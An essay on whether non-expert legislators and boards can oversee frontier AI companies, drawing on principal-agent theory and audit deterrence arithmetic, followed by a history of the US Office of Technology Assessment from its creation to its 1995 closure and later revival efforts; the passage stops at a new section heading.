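# Can non-experts oversee frontier AI development?

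## What it takes to oversee experts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of this work, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Legislators, presidents, ministers, judges and company directors have legal authority over these companies, but few of them could check a developer's technical claims themselves. A lay overseer is a person or body in this position, entitled to direct experts and hold them to account but unable to judge personally whether their claims are true.

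The difficulty of overseeing experts is much older than AI. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) takes up Max Weber's argument that professional officials keep their knowledge secret and so prevail over the legislators who nominally command them. If Weber was right, delegating a technical matter to experts amounts to giving up control of it, and a law on AI would do little more than ratify what developers had already decided. Economists and political scientists have since worked out when delegation has this result and when it doesn't. Most of their findings apply to AI, with a few exceptions.

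### Which decisions, and whose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take very large amounts of data and computing power to produce and have many different uses.

AI developers make four kinds of decisions that can affect people who have no say in them. The first is what to train, including the model's size, its data and the precautions taken. The second is how to use the model internally, since staff can put it to work as soon as it runs, well before any customer sees it. The third is release, the only one of the four that happens in public view. Here the developer decides who gets the model, with which safeguards, and whether to offer it as an online service or as files that anyone can copy and nobody can recall. The fourth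 is security, which covers who can reach the model's files and how hard they would be to steal.

Lay overseers have the legal means to get involved in AI development. Inside a company, the chief executive has formal authority over this work, and the board has authority over the chief executive. Outside it, legislatures can write rules, ministers and agencies can apply them, and courts can award damages or order someone to stop. The European Union has a law covering general-purpose models, and some governments now test models themselves. In 2026, legislators in 48 American states had introduced 1,346 AI bills by midyear, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Bills are easy to introduce, though, and most never become law.

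### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal is the person or body with authority to direct others, and the agent here is the person or organisation that does the work for the principal or under the principal's authority. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the same theory to "AI agents", which are software that acts by itself. People delegate to doctors, and doctors to specialists, because the other party is better at the job, but this difference in ability also causes the problem.

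*Abdication or Delegation?* (McCubbins, 1999) lists three conditions that together produce a loss for the principal: the agent can act first, so the principal can only react; their interests conflict; and the principal has no effective check, often because it chose the agent for expertise it lacks and so cannot evaluate it. All three plausibly hold between a legislature and an AI developer, but the principal-agent model fits them less well than it fits a company's board and the managers it hires and can fire. No legislature hired an AI developer. The developer is an agent only in the sense that it works under the state's authority, and it will go on building models whether or not anyone in government asked for them.

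*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the principal's ignorance into hidden information and hidden action. An insurer faces both. It does not know how ill an applicant already is (hidden information), and it cannot watch how carefully a customer drives once the policy starts (hidden action). Insurers address hidden information by asking for medical records, and hidden action by making customers pay part of each claim.

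Suppose an AI developer's tests show that a model gives real help to someone building a weapon, and the developer keeps the result to itself. This is hidden information, and to uncover it the overseer needs disclosure or a test of its own. Suppose instead that the developer promises to test every new version but skips one to meet a launch date. This is hidden action. Asking for the test results will not uncover it unless somebody also checks that the tests took place, so the overseer needs logs, inspectors or an employee willing to talk. Bommasani and colleagues find that outsiders are poorly informed about how developers acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release and what the models do afterwards. Both hidden information and hidden action are possible in each of these areas.

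Information asymmetry means that an agent knows things relevant to a decision that the principal does not. This only partly describes frontier AI, because developers themselves do not know some of what an overseer would most like to learn. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and say that a rigorous science of evaluating it is lacking. Penalties cannot make developers disclose what they have not found out.

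### The right to decide and control of the decision

A principal may have full legal power over decisions and still make none of them in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. They attribute the gap between the two to the superior's lack of information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows little will sensibly refrain, for fear of picking something worse.

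In their model a principal and an agent choose among projects that look identical until somebody studies them. The principal becomes informed with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, which gives her αB on average, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how far their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Leaving aside what it costs her to study, she can expect

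E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose that B is 100, E is 0.1, e is 0.8 and α is 0.5. The principal, who has all the formal authority, makes the real choice 10% of the time. The agent makes it 72% of the time, and in the remaining 18% there is no project. Her expected return is 46. If she doubles her own chance of being informed, her return rises to 52. If she instead brings the agent's interests closer to hers, raising α to 0.8, it rises to about 68. In this example, she gains more by changing what the agent wants than by studying harder. Studying harder also has a drawback, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects.

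Aghion and Tirole also identify circumstances that shift real authority to subordinates without changing the formal rules. An overloaded principal has no time to study each matter. Urgency has the same effect. Company directors who first look into the company's affairs when the annual report reaches them usually have to approve it. Splitting authority among several superiors weakens each of them. McCubbins makes a related point about the US system, where an agency can often escape punishment by pleasing a single party with the power to block legislation. A developer that faces a divided government is similarly protected.

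However, the argument for deference depends on α being above zero. The uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because what the agent wants is, on average, at least somewhat good for her too. A legislature that thinks a developer's preferred project is worse than no project should refuse it, no matter how little it understands the engineering. The case for rubber-stamping therefore depends on a belief about the developer's interests, and a layperson can form a view on those.

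### Patrols, alarms and whom to believe

Lupia and McCubbins describe three ways for a legislator to find out what an agent is doing. She can look for herself, ask the agent, or ask a knowledgeable third party. Looking for herself takes time and loses much of the benefit of delegating. The agent knows the answer but may not want to give it, and the third party may have an agenda of their own.

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) coined the names still used for two styles of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer looks for trouble through routine inspection. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer waits for outsiders to complain before acting. McCubbins and Schwartz think politicians have good reason to prefer alarms, because alarms take little effort, the trouble is by definition something constituents care about, and fixing it earns credit. They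 also think alarms secure more compliance.

Overseers who rely on others to raise the alarm need people close enough to notice problems. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to announce what they are considering, take comments and justify their decisions against the evidence, so affected groups hear of a plan while they can still object. The act does not bind private companies. Users can complain about a model after its release, but during training and internal use only the developer's employees and any outsiders it lets in are placed to notice problems. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful incidents, which would add to the few existing ways of raising the alarm.

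An alarm can also be false, or fail to ring because someone has a reason to keep quiet. Lupia and McCubbins therefore ask when a listener can learn anything from a speaker who knows more and may be lying. In their model the speaker tells a legislator that a proposal is better or worse for her than the status quo. She can believe it, ignore it, or pay to find out for herself. Four things help her, and if all four are missing she can learn nothing from the speaker:

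- The speaker probably wants the same outcome as she does.
- The speaker pays a penalty for lying.
- Somebody may verify the statement.
- Somebody has taken a visible and costly action, which shows that the matter is worth the cost to them.

Effort and penalties for lying both have limits as evidence. If a speaker puts a lot of effort into a proposal, a non-expert can infer that it would change things a good deal, but not whether she would like the change. Even a mild penalty is enough to keep the speaker honest if he stands to gain little from misleading her, but if he stands to gain a lot, he may lie and accept the penalty. She can therefore infer that a claim made under penalty is either true or a lie that gains the speaker more than the penalty takes away.

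Their 1998 book, *The Democratic Dilemma*, extended the argument to citizens and anyone else who must act on advice. Jurors, for example, start a trial knowing nothing about the case, but they believe witnesses they have never met because the other side's lawyer will cross-examine and false testimony can lead to prosecution. Without these outside forces, jurors would have to rely on a witness's character. Lupia's slides on the book, *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), give the minimum conditions for persuasion when there are no such forces. The listener must think it more likely than not that the speaker shares her interests, and must allow some chance that the speaker knows something. Those beliefs are enough for her to be persuaded, but she will choose well only if they are also correct.

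Lupia counts people as competent if they choose as they would have chosen with more information. In his exit poll on five competing insurance initiatives in California in 1988, badly informed voters who knew where the main interests stood voted much like well-informed ones. He and McCubbins also ran laboratory experiments in which they paid subjects a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told the subjects heads or tails, and hidden die rolls determined what the adviser knew and whether he profited when they were right. Some trials added penalties, verification or a cost for speaking. Lupia concludes that people in such settings can choose competently without knowing the details.

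This is encouraging, but AI policy is a harder case. A coin toss has a definite result, and Californians could easily guess what insurers wanted. In AI, as *Transformer* points out, many of the people who understand the technology work for the companies with the most at stake in its regulation. Few knowledgeable speakers therefore have visibly separate interests.

### An audit in numbers

Verification and penalties can be put together in one small calculation. Suppose a developer gains G by concealing a bad test result. An outside auditor (a body independent of the developer that examines its models, records or safety claims) looks into the matter with probability p. If the auditor looks, it detects the concealment with probability d, and the developer then pays a penalty F. Assume that the developer keeps the gain either way. Concealment pays as long as G is larger than the penalty the developer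 should expect, and stops paying when

p × d × F > G.

Suppose a developer gains 100 from concealment (G) and the penalty if caught is 400 (F). To deter the developer, the probability of an audit (p) times the probability that the audit detects the concealment (d) must exceed 0.25. An auditor who detects half of all concealments must therefore audit more than half the time, while one who detects nine in ten needs to audit only about 28% of the time. An auditor who detects only a fifth cannot deter the developer even by auditing every time, unless the legislature raises the penalty above 500.

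The best argument that lay oversight of experts can work is that technical skill enters this calculation only through d. A legislature with no technical skill could set F by statute, set p through a budget and a right of entry, and hire people to supply d.

Lupia and McCubbins include another factor, the chance that a liar who is caught is then punished. If that chance is one half, p × d in the example must exceed 0.5, and the auditor who detects half of all cases no longer deters anyone. Being first with a new model could also be worth more to a company than any fine it can pay. Even a brilliant auditor will have a low d if the developer chooses what the auditor sees. And punishing concealment gives a developer no reason to look for dangers it would rather not know about, unless the law also punishes not looking.

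A layperson who hires an auditor may find it hard to pick a good one, because good and bad auditors may sound equally confident. The overseer can test an auditor by planting known faults and counting how many the auditor finds. It can also give two rivals the same job and see where they disagree. Experiments in which experts debate before a lay judge use the same idea. Lupia and McCubbins favour adversaries because each has a motive to expose the other. None of these methods requires much engineering, but the overseer has to think of using them.

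### Questions that experts cannot settle

An overseer's lack of technical expertise is a handicap on some questions but not on others. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a technical question, best put to people who can test it. How much of that risk a country should accept in return for faster medical research is a question of value. Knowing how to train models gives no one special standing to answer it, and the people who would bear the risk have a better claim to decide than the people who would profit.

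In a 2023 survey of Californians cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 31% of respondents said they were worried about generative AI and 17% pessimistic, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited. Better information would change some of these people's minds, but others would still disagree about jobs, security or how much disruption is tolerable. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has argued for involving people other than computer scientists. In an interview transcribed in GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, he recalls Henry Kissinger's account of how physicists worked out nuclear deterrence in the 1950s with historians, economists and other social scientists.

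The two kinds of question overlap. "The model is safe to release" includes a decision about how much danger is acceptable, even though it sounds like a finding. Choosing which dangers to test for is partly a decision about whose harm matters. A lay overseer who accepts such statements as pure engineering gives up her rightful part of the decision, often without noticing.

### How much must the overseer understand?

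Schmidt is also the best-known holder of the view that outsiders cannot oversee AI development. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible," he told NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 (Fortune, 2023). According to Futurism, he added that nobody in government could get it right and that he would rather have the companies define reasonable boundaries. He wanted the main companies to agree to avoid a race to the bottom. Not everyone in the industry shared this view. Semafor reported that month that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was asking governments to write policy frameworks. Schmidt seems to have changed his position by October, when the Harvard Gazette (2023) reported the view that governments would need to lead on regulation, however hard it was to foresee every misuse.

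Schmidt's premise may well be true of most legislators, but his conclusion doesn't follow. If outsiders cannot understand the technology, they also cannot tell whether the companies are keeping their agreement, and the companies' interests are in doubt. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, Schmidt was asking the public to believe a speaker with a motive to mislead, without offering a penalty for lying or a way to verify the claims.

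In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) starts from similar doubts but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the knowledge they would need to write rules for AI, and that special rules invite capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. He would rely on general law, such as liability for harm and for fraud, which courts apply case by case. Laypeople would still decide, since judges and juries are not engineers either, but they would have a concrete injury to examine. Waiting for an injury is an advantage with ordinary harms, but it is too late for irreversible ones, which Bommasani and colleagues think possible.

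McCubbins takes the opposite view from Schmidt. He writes that legislators "need not master the technical details" of a policy to oversee those who carry it out. Legislators need enough information to infer whether these agents are serving their interests, and well-designed institutions can provide it. The audit example illustrates this position.

*Transformer* describes a more modest requirement, the one behind the training programmes for congressional staff: "enough technical literacy to know which questions to ask, which answers to distrust". Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, wants Congress to hire more experts of its own, and says it helps to have a broker who can show legislators what others are leaving out. On this view, institutions provide most of the oversight, but an overseer without technical literacy will not know which institutions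 to build or notice when one stops working.

McCubbins seems right that overseers don't have to be able to do the experts' job. But the legislators he describes still have to judge whose interests match theirs, whether an auditor is competent and whether a penalty is large enough to deter, and complete ignorance of AI would probably make that harder. How much they need to know is hard to settle by theory. The record of lay overseers in other technical fields, and recently in AI, is better evidence, and we can ask four questions about each case.

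1. Did the overseer learn what mattered in time? A true report that arrives after the model is public, or after the drug is on sale, may be useful to historians.
2. Could the overseer tell sound claims from unsound ones? It makes no difference whether the ability was the overseer's own, came from hired staff or came from setting rivals against each other.
3. Did the overseer have the power to change the outcome? Advice that experts were free to ignore fails here, unless they had some reason to fear ignoring it.
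4. Did the overseer use that power for reasons tied to the evidence? A legislature that blocks a dangerous project to please a donor has been lucky. One that weighs good evidence carefully and turns out to be wrong has still done its job.

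## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

From 1974 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied technologies for the US Congress, explaining what each could do, its likely effects and the policy options. Its staff could not regulate anyone and did not tell Congress how to vote, so OTA is a fair test of how much a legislature gains from good explanations alone.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

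In the early 1960s Congress was voting on a fast-growing science budget, and much of its advice came from the people who would spend the money. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained about this in 1963. The same year George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, admitted that members had to take a great deal on faith. Presidents had their own scientific advisers, though Richard Nixon abolished their committee in 1973 after some of them opposed his plans before Congress. Congress had the General Accounting Office, which audited programmes after the fact, and a unit of the Library of Congress that later became the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

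Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted an office that would watch new technologies and warn of the damage they might do, especially to the environment, while there was still time to act. Critics suspected it would be a form of regulation and called it "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that nobody could trace even the past effects of technology, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) shows that the sponsors responded by playing down the early warnings and promoting the office as a source of information independent of the president. Representative Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House that agency experts left it "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The bill passed the House in February 1972 by 256 votes to 118, with Democrats in favour by 180 to 39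 and Republicans split 76 to 79.

Just before the vote, Jack Brooks of Texas pointed out that the president would have influence over seven of the eleven members of the proposed governing board. His amendment gave the seats to members of Congress instead. After negotiations with the Senate, the board had three senators and three representatives from each party, plus a nonvoting director.

This design met two of the conditions that, according to Lupia and McCubbins, let a listener learn from someone who knows more. The board chose the director and could dismiss him, so his interests were close to those of Congress. Neither party had a majority on the board, so a director who slanted the work towards one party would have turned half the board against him.

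### From a request to a report

OTA described its procedure in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. A less friendly description comes from Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Together they give these steps:

1. A committee chair asked for a study. The board or the director could also start one, but most requests came from a chair and the committee's senior minority member together. OTA's staff often suggested the idea to them.
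2. Staff checked that they had the resources, that they could add something useful, and that both parties were interested. The board then decided whether to go ahead.
3. A small project team recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people. Scientists and engineers sat with representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups, who often wanted opposite things.
4. The team did the research and the writing, and contracted large parts out to specialists. The panel usually met three times to criticise the work.
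5. Outside reviewers, as many as 100 of them for some reports, commented on the draft. The team chose which comments to accept, but a memo to the director and the board had to list the major criticisms and OTA's responses.
6. The board took about two weeks to review the report, and OTA then published it.

The finished report set out options with the case for and against each, and recommended none. Some members of Congress wanted recommendations. George Brown, a California Democrat on the board, told the Associated Press that OTA should at least have the chance to name the best option (Reppert, 1988, *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*). But a recommendation would have mixed the technical findings with a judgement about what the country should want, and that judgement was for Congress to make. It also helped that the panel had no veto. The National Academies, the main alternative source of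 scientific advice, usually look for a recommendation that all their experts can accept, which can hide disagreements that legislators need to know about.

For a lay reader, the memo was probably the most valuable part of this procedure. A senator who cannot check a calculation can still see that an opponent objected to it and whether the reply answers the objection. It is less clear how many senators did this. Warner found that board meetings averaged less than an hour and that the board usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation, after aides had settled any difficulties.

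OTA also had more legal power than a think tank. Executive agencies had to give it the information it asked for, and its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. But the law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. An office with the same powers and limits today could demand an AI developer's test results but could not test a model itself.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, the latter worth about $33 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 for the agency's last decade, and contractors did much of the remaining work. OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full assessment typically ran to 200 or 300 pages and, by Warner's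 figures, cost $500,000 on average.

### Trouble in 1977, and the repairs

In its early years, some Republicans saw OTA as an extension of Senator Edward Kennedy's staff. Kennedy was the board's first chairman, and he proposed the first study. Drug manufacturers and government experts had contradicted each other before his health subcommittee over whether generic drugs were viable, and he wanted the question settled. Resolving disputes between experts is a proper job for such an office, but the board approved the study without waiting a month for a meeting of the outside advisory council that the law had also set up. Kunkle attributes the 1975 resignation of the council's chairman, Harold Brown, to this kind of treatment.

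Daddario, OTA's first director, resigned in 1977. Critics accused Kennedy of trying to give the job to his longtime assistant Ellis Mottur. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, left the board, complaining that Kennedy dominated the office. Mottur withdrew, and the board appointed Russell Peterson, an environmentalist and former governor of Delaware. Peterson tried to return to Daddario's original idea and drew up his own list of subjects to study. His overseers did not want an office with its own agenda, and he lasted barely a year. In 1979 Senator James Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that funded OTA, passed on colleagues' complaints that its studies were mediocre and ended up in a warehouse.

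John Gibbons, a physicist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took over that year, and many insiders thought he was OTA's last chance. He stopped the cost overruns and surveyed the committees every year about what they needed. In 1988 he told Reppert that conservatives and business supported the office. But analysts who work mainly on what committees ask for will seldom warn of problems the committees haven't thought about, and Daddario had wanted the office to provide such warnings.

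### Ashton Carter and "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defences that would remove the threat of nuclear missiles. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", and Congress had to decide how much to spend on weapons that did not exist. OTA's staff expected a request for a study and hired Ashton Carter, a former OTA employee who was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later became secretary of defense. Carter had full access to classified information but found that he could explain the subject adequately without it, because the important features depended on well-known physics.

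The new idea in Star Wars was to destroy missiles while their engines were still burning. For those few minutes, a missile is a large, hot and fairly fragile target. Afterwards it releases up to ten warheads, possibly with many decoys, and defence becomes much harder. The defence would use lasers, particle beams and similar "directed-energy" weapons, many of them on satellites.

Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, tested this idea against possible Soviet countermeasures. The American MX missile burned for three minutes, until it reached an altitude of about 200 kilometres. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile of similar size could finish burning in under a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried 25% less payload. That would cut the time for shooting at it by more than two-thirds and keep it inside the atmosphere, where some of the beams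 could not reach it. The Soviet Union could also add decoys and shielding, or attack the satellites.

Carter had other reasons for pessimism. Cities are so concentrated and fragile that it would be disastrous if even a small fraction of missiles got through. The defence would not stop bombers or cruise missiles. No one had yet built the necessary devices even in a laboratory, and he thought that combining them into a reliable system would be harder than building them.

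Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect missile defence was too unlikely for the public to count on or for the government to base its policy on. The office did not make recommendations, but this came close to one. He was less definite about an imperfect defence, which might protect American missiles or make a limited attack less attractive. To judge that, he wrote, the public and policy makers would need a precise statement of the defence's purpose, and the administration had not given one. A legislator who knew no physics could have asked the Pentagon for that statement.

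Because this was a background paper and not a full assessment, OTA skipped some of its usual checks. The board did not have to approve the text. It did not have to approve the $29,700 cost either, since the director could spend up to $30,000 on his own authority. An Army official who read the draft warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but by Warner's account OTA never asked for formal clearance. Board members received the paper on 23 April 1984. Senator Larry Pressler released it the next day, and on 25 April Gibbons read long passages from it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

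On 4 June the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper because of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outsiders: the physicist Charles Townes, the former Pentagon official William Perry and a retired Air Force general, Glenn Kent. All three advised him to keep it, and he did.

This review was weaker evidence than it sounds. Warner objected that none of the three reviewers was sympathetic to missile defence, and Carter's acknowledgements thank a Glenn A. Kent for his help. But the critics also had a stake in the dispute, since they included the missile-defence office's own study team. A legislator deciding whom to believe would have done better to check Carter's sources. His figures on fast-burning missiles came from work for the Defense Department, which had no reason to make its own programme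 look hopeless.

Republican senators tried to have OTA investigated. James McClure of Idaho wrote to the FBI, which said it could not act without a request from the board or an affected agency. Orrin Hatch of Utah went to the Senate Ethics Committee. According to Kunkle, the charges of leaking secrets did not hold up. By 1988 Peter Sharfman, who had managed the paper, was telling Reppert that its findings were conventional wisdom and that the missile-defence office would agree with them. Sharfman was defending his own work, but the United States never deployed the shield that Reagan described, which is consistent with the paper's findings.

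Congress kept funding the research, though with less money than Reagan wanted. It cut one year's request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, according to a press report kept by the Reagan Library (2025). Carter's paper may have contributed, but budget deficits and worries about arms control also favoured cuts, and there is no good way to separate their effects. The board had already ordered a full assessment in March 1984, before the paper came out. Carter sat on the assessment's advisory panel, where Warner counted about four opponents of missile defence for every sympathiser. A later OTA study went further than Carter, finding that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it in earnest, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*. Congress therefore had a good technical answer many years before any deployment. It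 used its full control of the money to slow the programme down, but it is unclear whether the physics was among its reasons.

### The polygraph study

The effect of OTA's 1983 study of lie detectors is easier to trace. The Reagan administration wanted to use polygraph tests on many more federal employees. Jack Brooks, the Texan who had redesigned OTA's board and now chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, asked OTA what the scientific evidence was. OTA reviewed the existing research and found some evidence that polygraphs do better than chance when examiners question people about a specific incident, but very little evidence that they work for screening employees in general.

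Screening is harder partly because few of the people tested are spies. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 employees are spies and that the test is right 90% of the time about spies and innocent people alike. It will flag four or five spies and about 100 innocent people, so at least 95% of the people it flags will be innocent. A legislator can follow this arithmetic without knowing how a polygraph works.

Brooks's committee published its own report that November under a critical title, *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1983). Four years later the House debated a bill on polygraph testing by private employers. GovInfo's *Office of Technology Assessment* lists an excerpt from OTA's study in the Congressional Record for 4 November 1987, the day the House passed the bill. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act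 became law in 1988. It bans most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs but lets them test suspects in some investigations of specific losses, which is close to the distinction OTA had drawn.

Unions and civil liberties groups had wanted such a law for years, so OTA does not deserve all the credit. The act also exempts government employers, so it did not protect the federal workers whose treatment had prompted the study. Even so, Congress used the finding much more directly than it used Carter's. The question was narrower, researchers had already done relevant experiments, and no multibillion-dollar programme depended on the answer.

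### Complaints about the office

Even OTA's supporters complained that it was slow. A report that takes 18 months is not much use to a committee that votes in six, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports had arrived after the decision. OTA's staff also testified, gave briefings and wrote shorter memoranda, as its defenders point out, but an analyst who briefs a member halfway through a study offers conclusions that the panel and reviewers haven't yet criticised. An office can answer faster by checking less, but Carter's paper showed how that could go wrong.

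Republicans had complained of bias since Kennedy's time. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that OTA's studies followed Kennedy's opinions, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress as a Democrat, replied that the analysts could see the technology wouldn't work as claimed, so they said so. Warner criticised Carter's paper but judged OTA's quality controls as a whole to be as careful as those of its sister agencies. Richard Sclove objected on different grounds in a 2010 report for the Wilson Center, arguing that analysts make value judgements when they decide what to study and which effects count, and that OTA's air of objectivity hid those judgements. This seems partly right, though OTA did leave the final choice to Congress.

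Others said OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the 1995 bill that closed it, told the House that CRS and the General Accounting Office could do the same studies. Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii replied that the accounting office employed auditors and that CRS was busy answering members' requests. The accounting office did not publish a technology assessment for another seven years, which mostly supports Inouye's view.

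The complaint that OTA had few users was perhaps the greatest threat to its survival. Ordinary members could ask for a briefing or a background paper, but only a committee chair, the board or the director could start a full assessment, OTA's main product. Most of the 535 members of Congress therefore never commissioned one.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. The House did not appoint its members to OTA's board, and its Appropriations Committee proposed to end OTA's funding. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, offered an amendment to move most of the money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), cutting the budget from $22 million to $15 million. Sternberg reports in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides* that the House approved a rescue plan with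 bipartisan support. The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the transfer because it thought a merger would harm CRS. The final law gave OTA $3.6 million to close down.

Low demand seems the weakest of the several explanations for OTA's closure. In 1988 OTA had about 30 assessments under way at once, nearly all of them requested by committees. Its appropriation, before inflation, was still growing in fiscal 1995. But OTA depended on the goodwill of committee chairs, and every chair changed when Republicans took control of Congress. Much of the demand for its work had come from people who no longer ran committees.

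Party politics clearly played some part. CRS thinks the old criticisms probably made the closure easier, and Gibbons's departure in 1993 to become President Bill Clinton's science adviser can't have reassured Republicans. But the closure came very late to be revenge for Star Wars. In 1984, when Republicans were angriest, they held the White House and the Senate, yet OTA's budget rose from $14.8 million that year to $15.6 million the next. Democrats controlled the House, however, and would have resisted closure. In 1995 some prominent Republicans, including Henry Hyde, argued for saving OTA's work, and even Packard said it had done a good job.

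Budget cutting best explains why Congress closed OTA when it did. The closure saved only about 1% of what Congress spent on itself, but leaders who planned to cut other people's programmes wanted to show that they had cut their own. This doesn't explain why they closed OTA instead of trimming all the congressional agencies a little more.

In his 1996 book *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that OTA's neutrality was a strategy for survival. Experts who work for one master, such as a president, do well by taking his side, but a legislature's members disagree with one another, so its experts are safer taking nobody's side. OTA learned this after 1977. Kunkle, writing just before OTA closed, saw a drawback in this strategy. By avoiding controversy, OTA had come to look like CRS, which made it hard to say why Congress needed both.

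Bimber's account fits the years from 1979 to 1994 well, including OTA's survival of the row over Carter. It also helps explain OTA's closure in 1995, if we add that a neutral agency makes few enemies but also has few champions. The Congressional Budget Office regularly annoys both parties, but Congress cannot easily run its budget process without the office's cost estimates, whereas no procedure in Congress depended on a report from OTA. This reading is plausible, but it rests on only one closure. It suggests that a technical adviser is safer when the law requires legislators to have its report before they act.

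### Replacements and revivals

The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), took on some of OTA's work. Congress paid for a pilot study, and in November 2002 GAO published an assessment of biometric technology for border security, with advice from 35 outside experts. Later funding for this work was modest and irregular, and in 2004 the House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a technology centre at GAO. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 technology assessments in 18 years, about as many reports as OTA completed in a single year. Congress pressed for more, and in 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 people, with plans for as many as 140. Some of the team audit federal programmes.

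GAO, like OTA before it, uses outside experts and several rounds of review. GAO also lets agencies that supply information comment on the draft, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology offices. In 1984, Warner had asked OTA to adopt a similar rule. Such a rule lets the people under study point out mistakes before publication, and it might have spared Gibbons some of his trouble.

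Also in 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration finished a study, ordered by Congress, of Congress's needs for scientific advice. It found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and that the number of hearings had fallen by 63% between the 1979–80 and 2015–16 Congresses. Congress was losing the people who could read and use reports, so more reports would not be enough. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating an office under a congressional science adviser, who would help committees recruit experts. It did not evaluate reopening OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the academy's panel, told a House hearing that he doubted a revived OTA would keep Congress's support, because Congress had chosen for 25 years not to reopen it.

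Several European parliaments built offices of their own and kept them. Germany's dates from 1990. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs it under contract, and a Bundestag committee with members from all the party groups chooses its subjects. France's office, created in 1983, involves politicians more directly. Its 18 deputies and 18 senators write the reports themselves with expert help, which gives some legislators a personal stake in the work. Britain's office, founded in 1989, is best known for briefings of about four pages, which suit readers with little time. Both advantages could have helped OTA in 1995, though short briefings leave less room for the detail that made its reports persuasive.

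Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, but the final spending act left the money out. The latest attempt is H.R. 10946, a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, which Representative Mark Takano of California introduced on 29 October 2026 with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Even a technically trained legislator oversees most subjects as a layperson. In the announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, 2026), Sean Casten says he is confident judging energy technologies but can't claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or on gene drives, which spread engineered genes through wild populations.

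The bill would require the office to answer questions within two weeks, as Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. This addresses the old complaint that OTA was slow, but two weeks is too short for advisory panels or outside reviews like those OTA used. The office could tell a member of Congress what experts already know about an AI model, but probably not much about questions nobody has studied. Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. They would bring current knowledge, but an analyst who expects to return to an AI company in a few months has a reason to soften criticism of it.

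The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request for a revived office was $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget after adjusting for inflation. The bill had only just been introduced when Will's article appeared on 2 November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Similar bills in earlier Congresses did not advance.

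## How members of Congress learn about technology, and how they have handled AI

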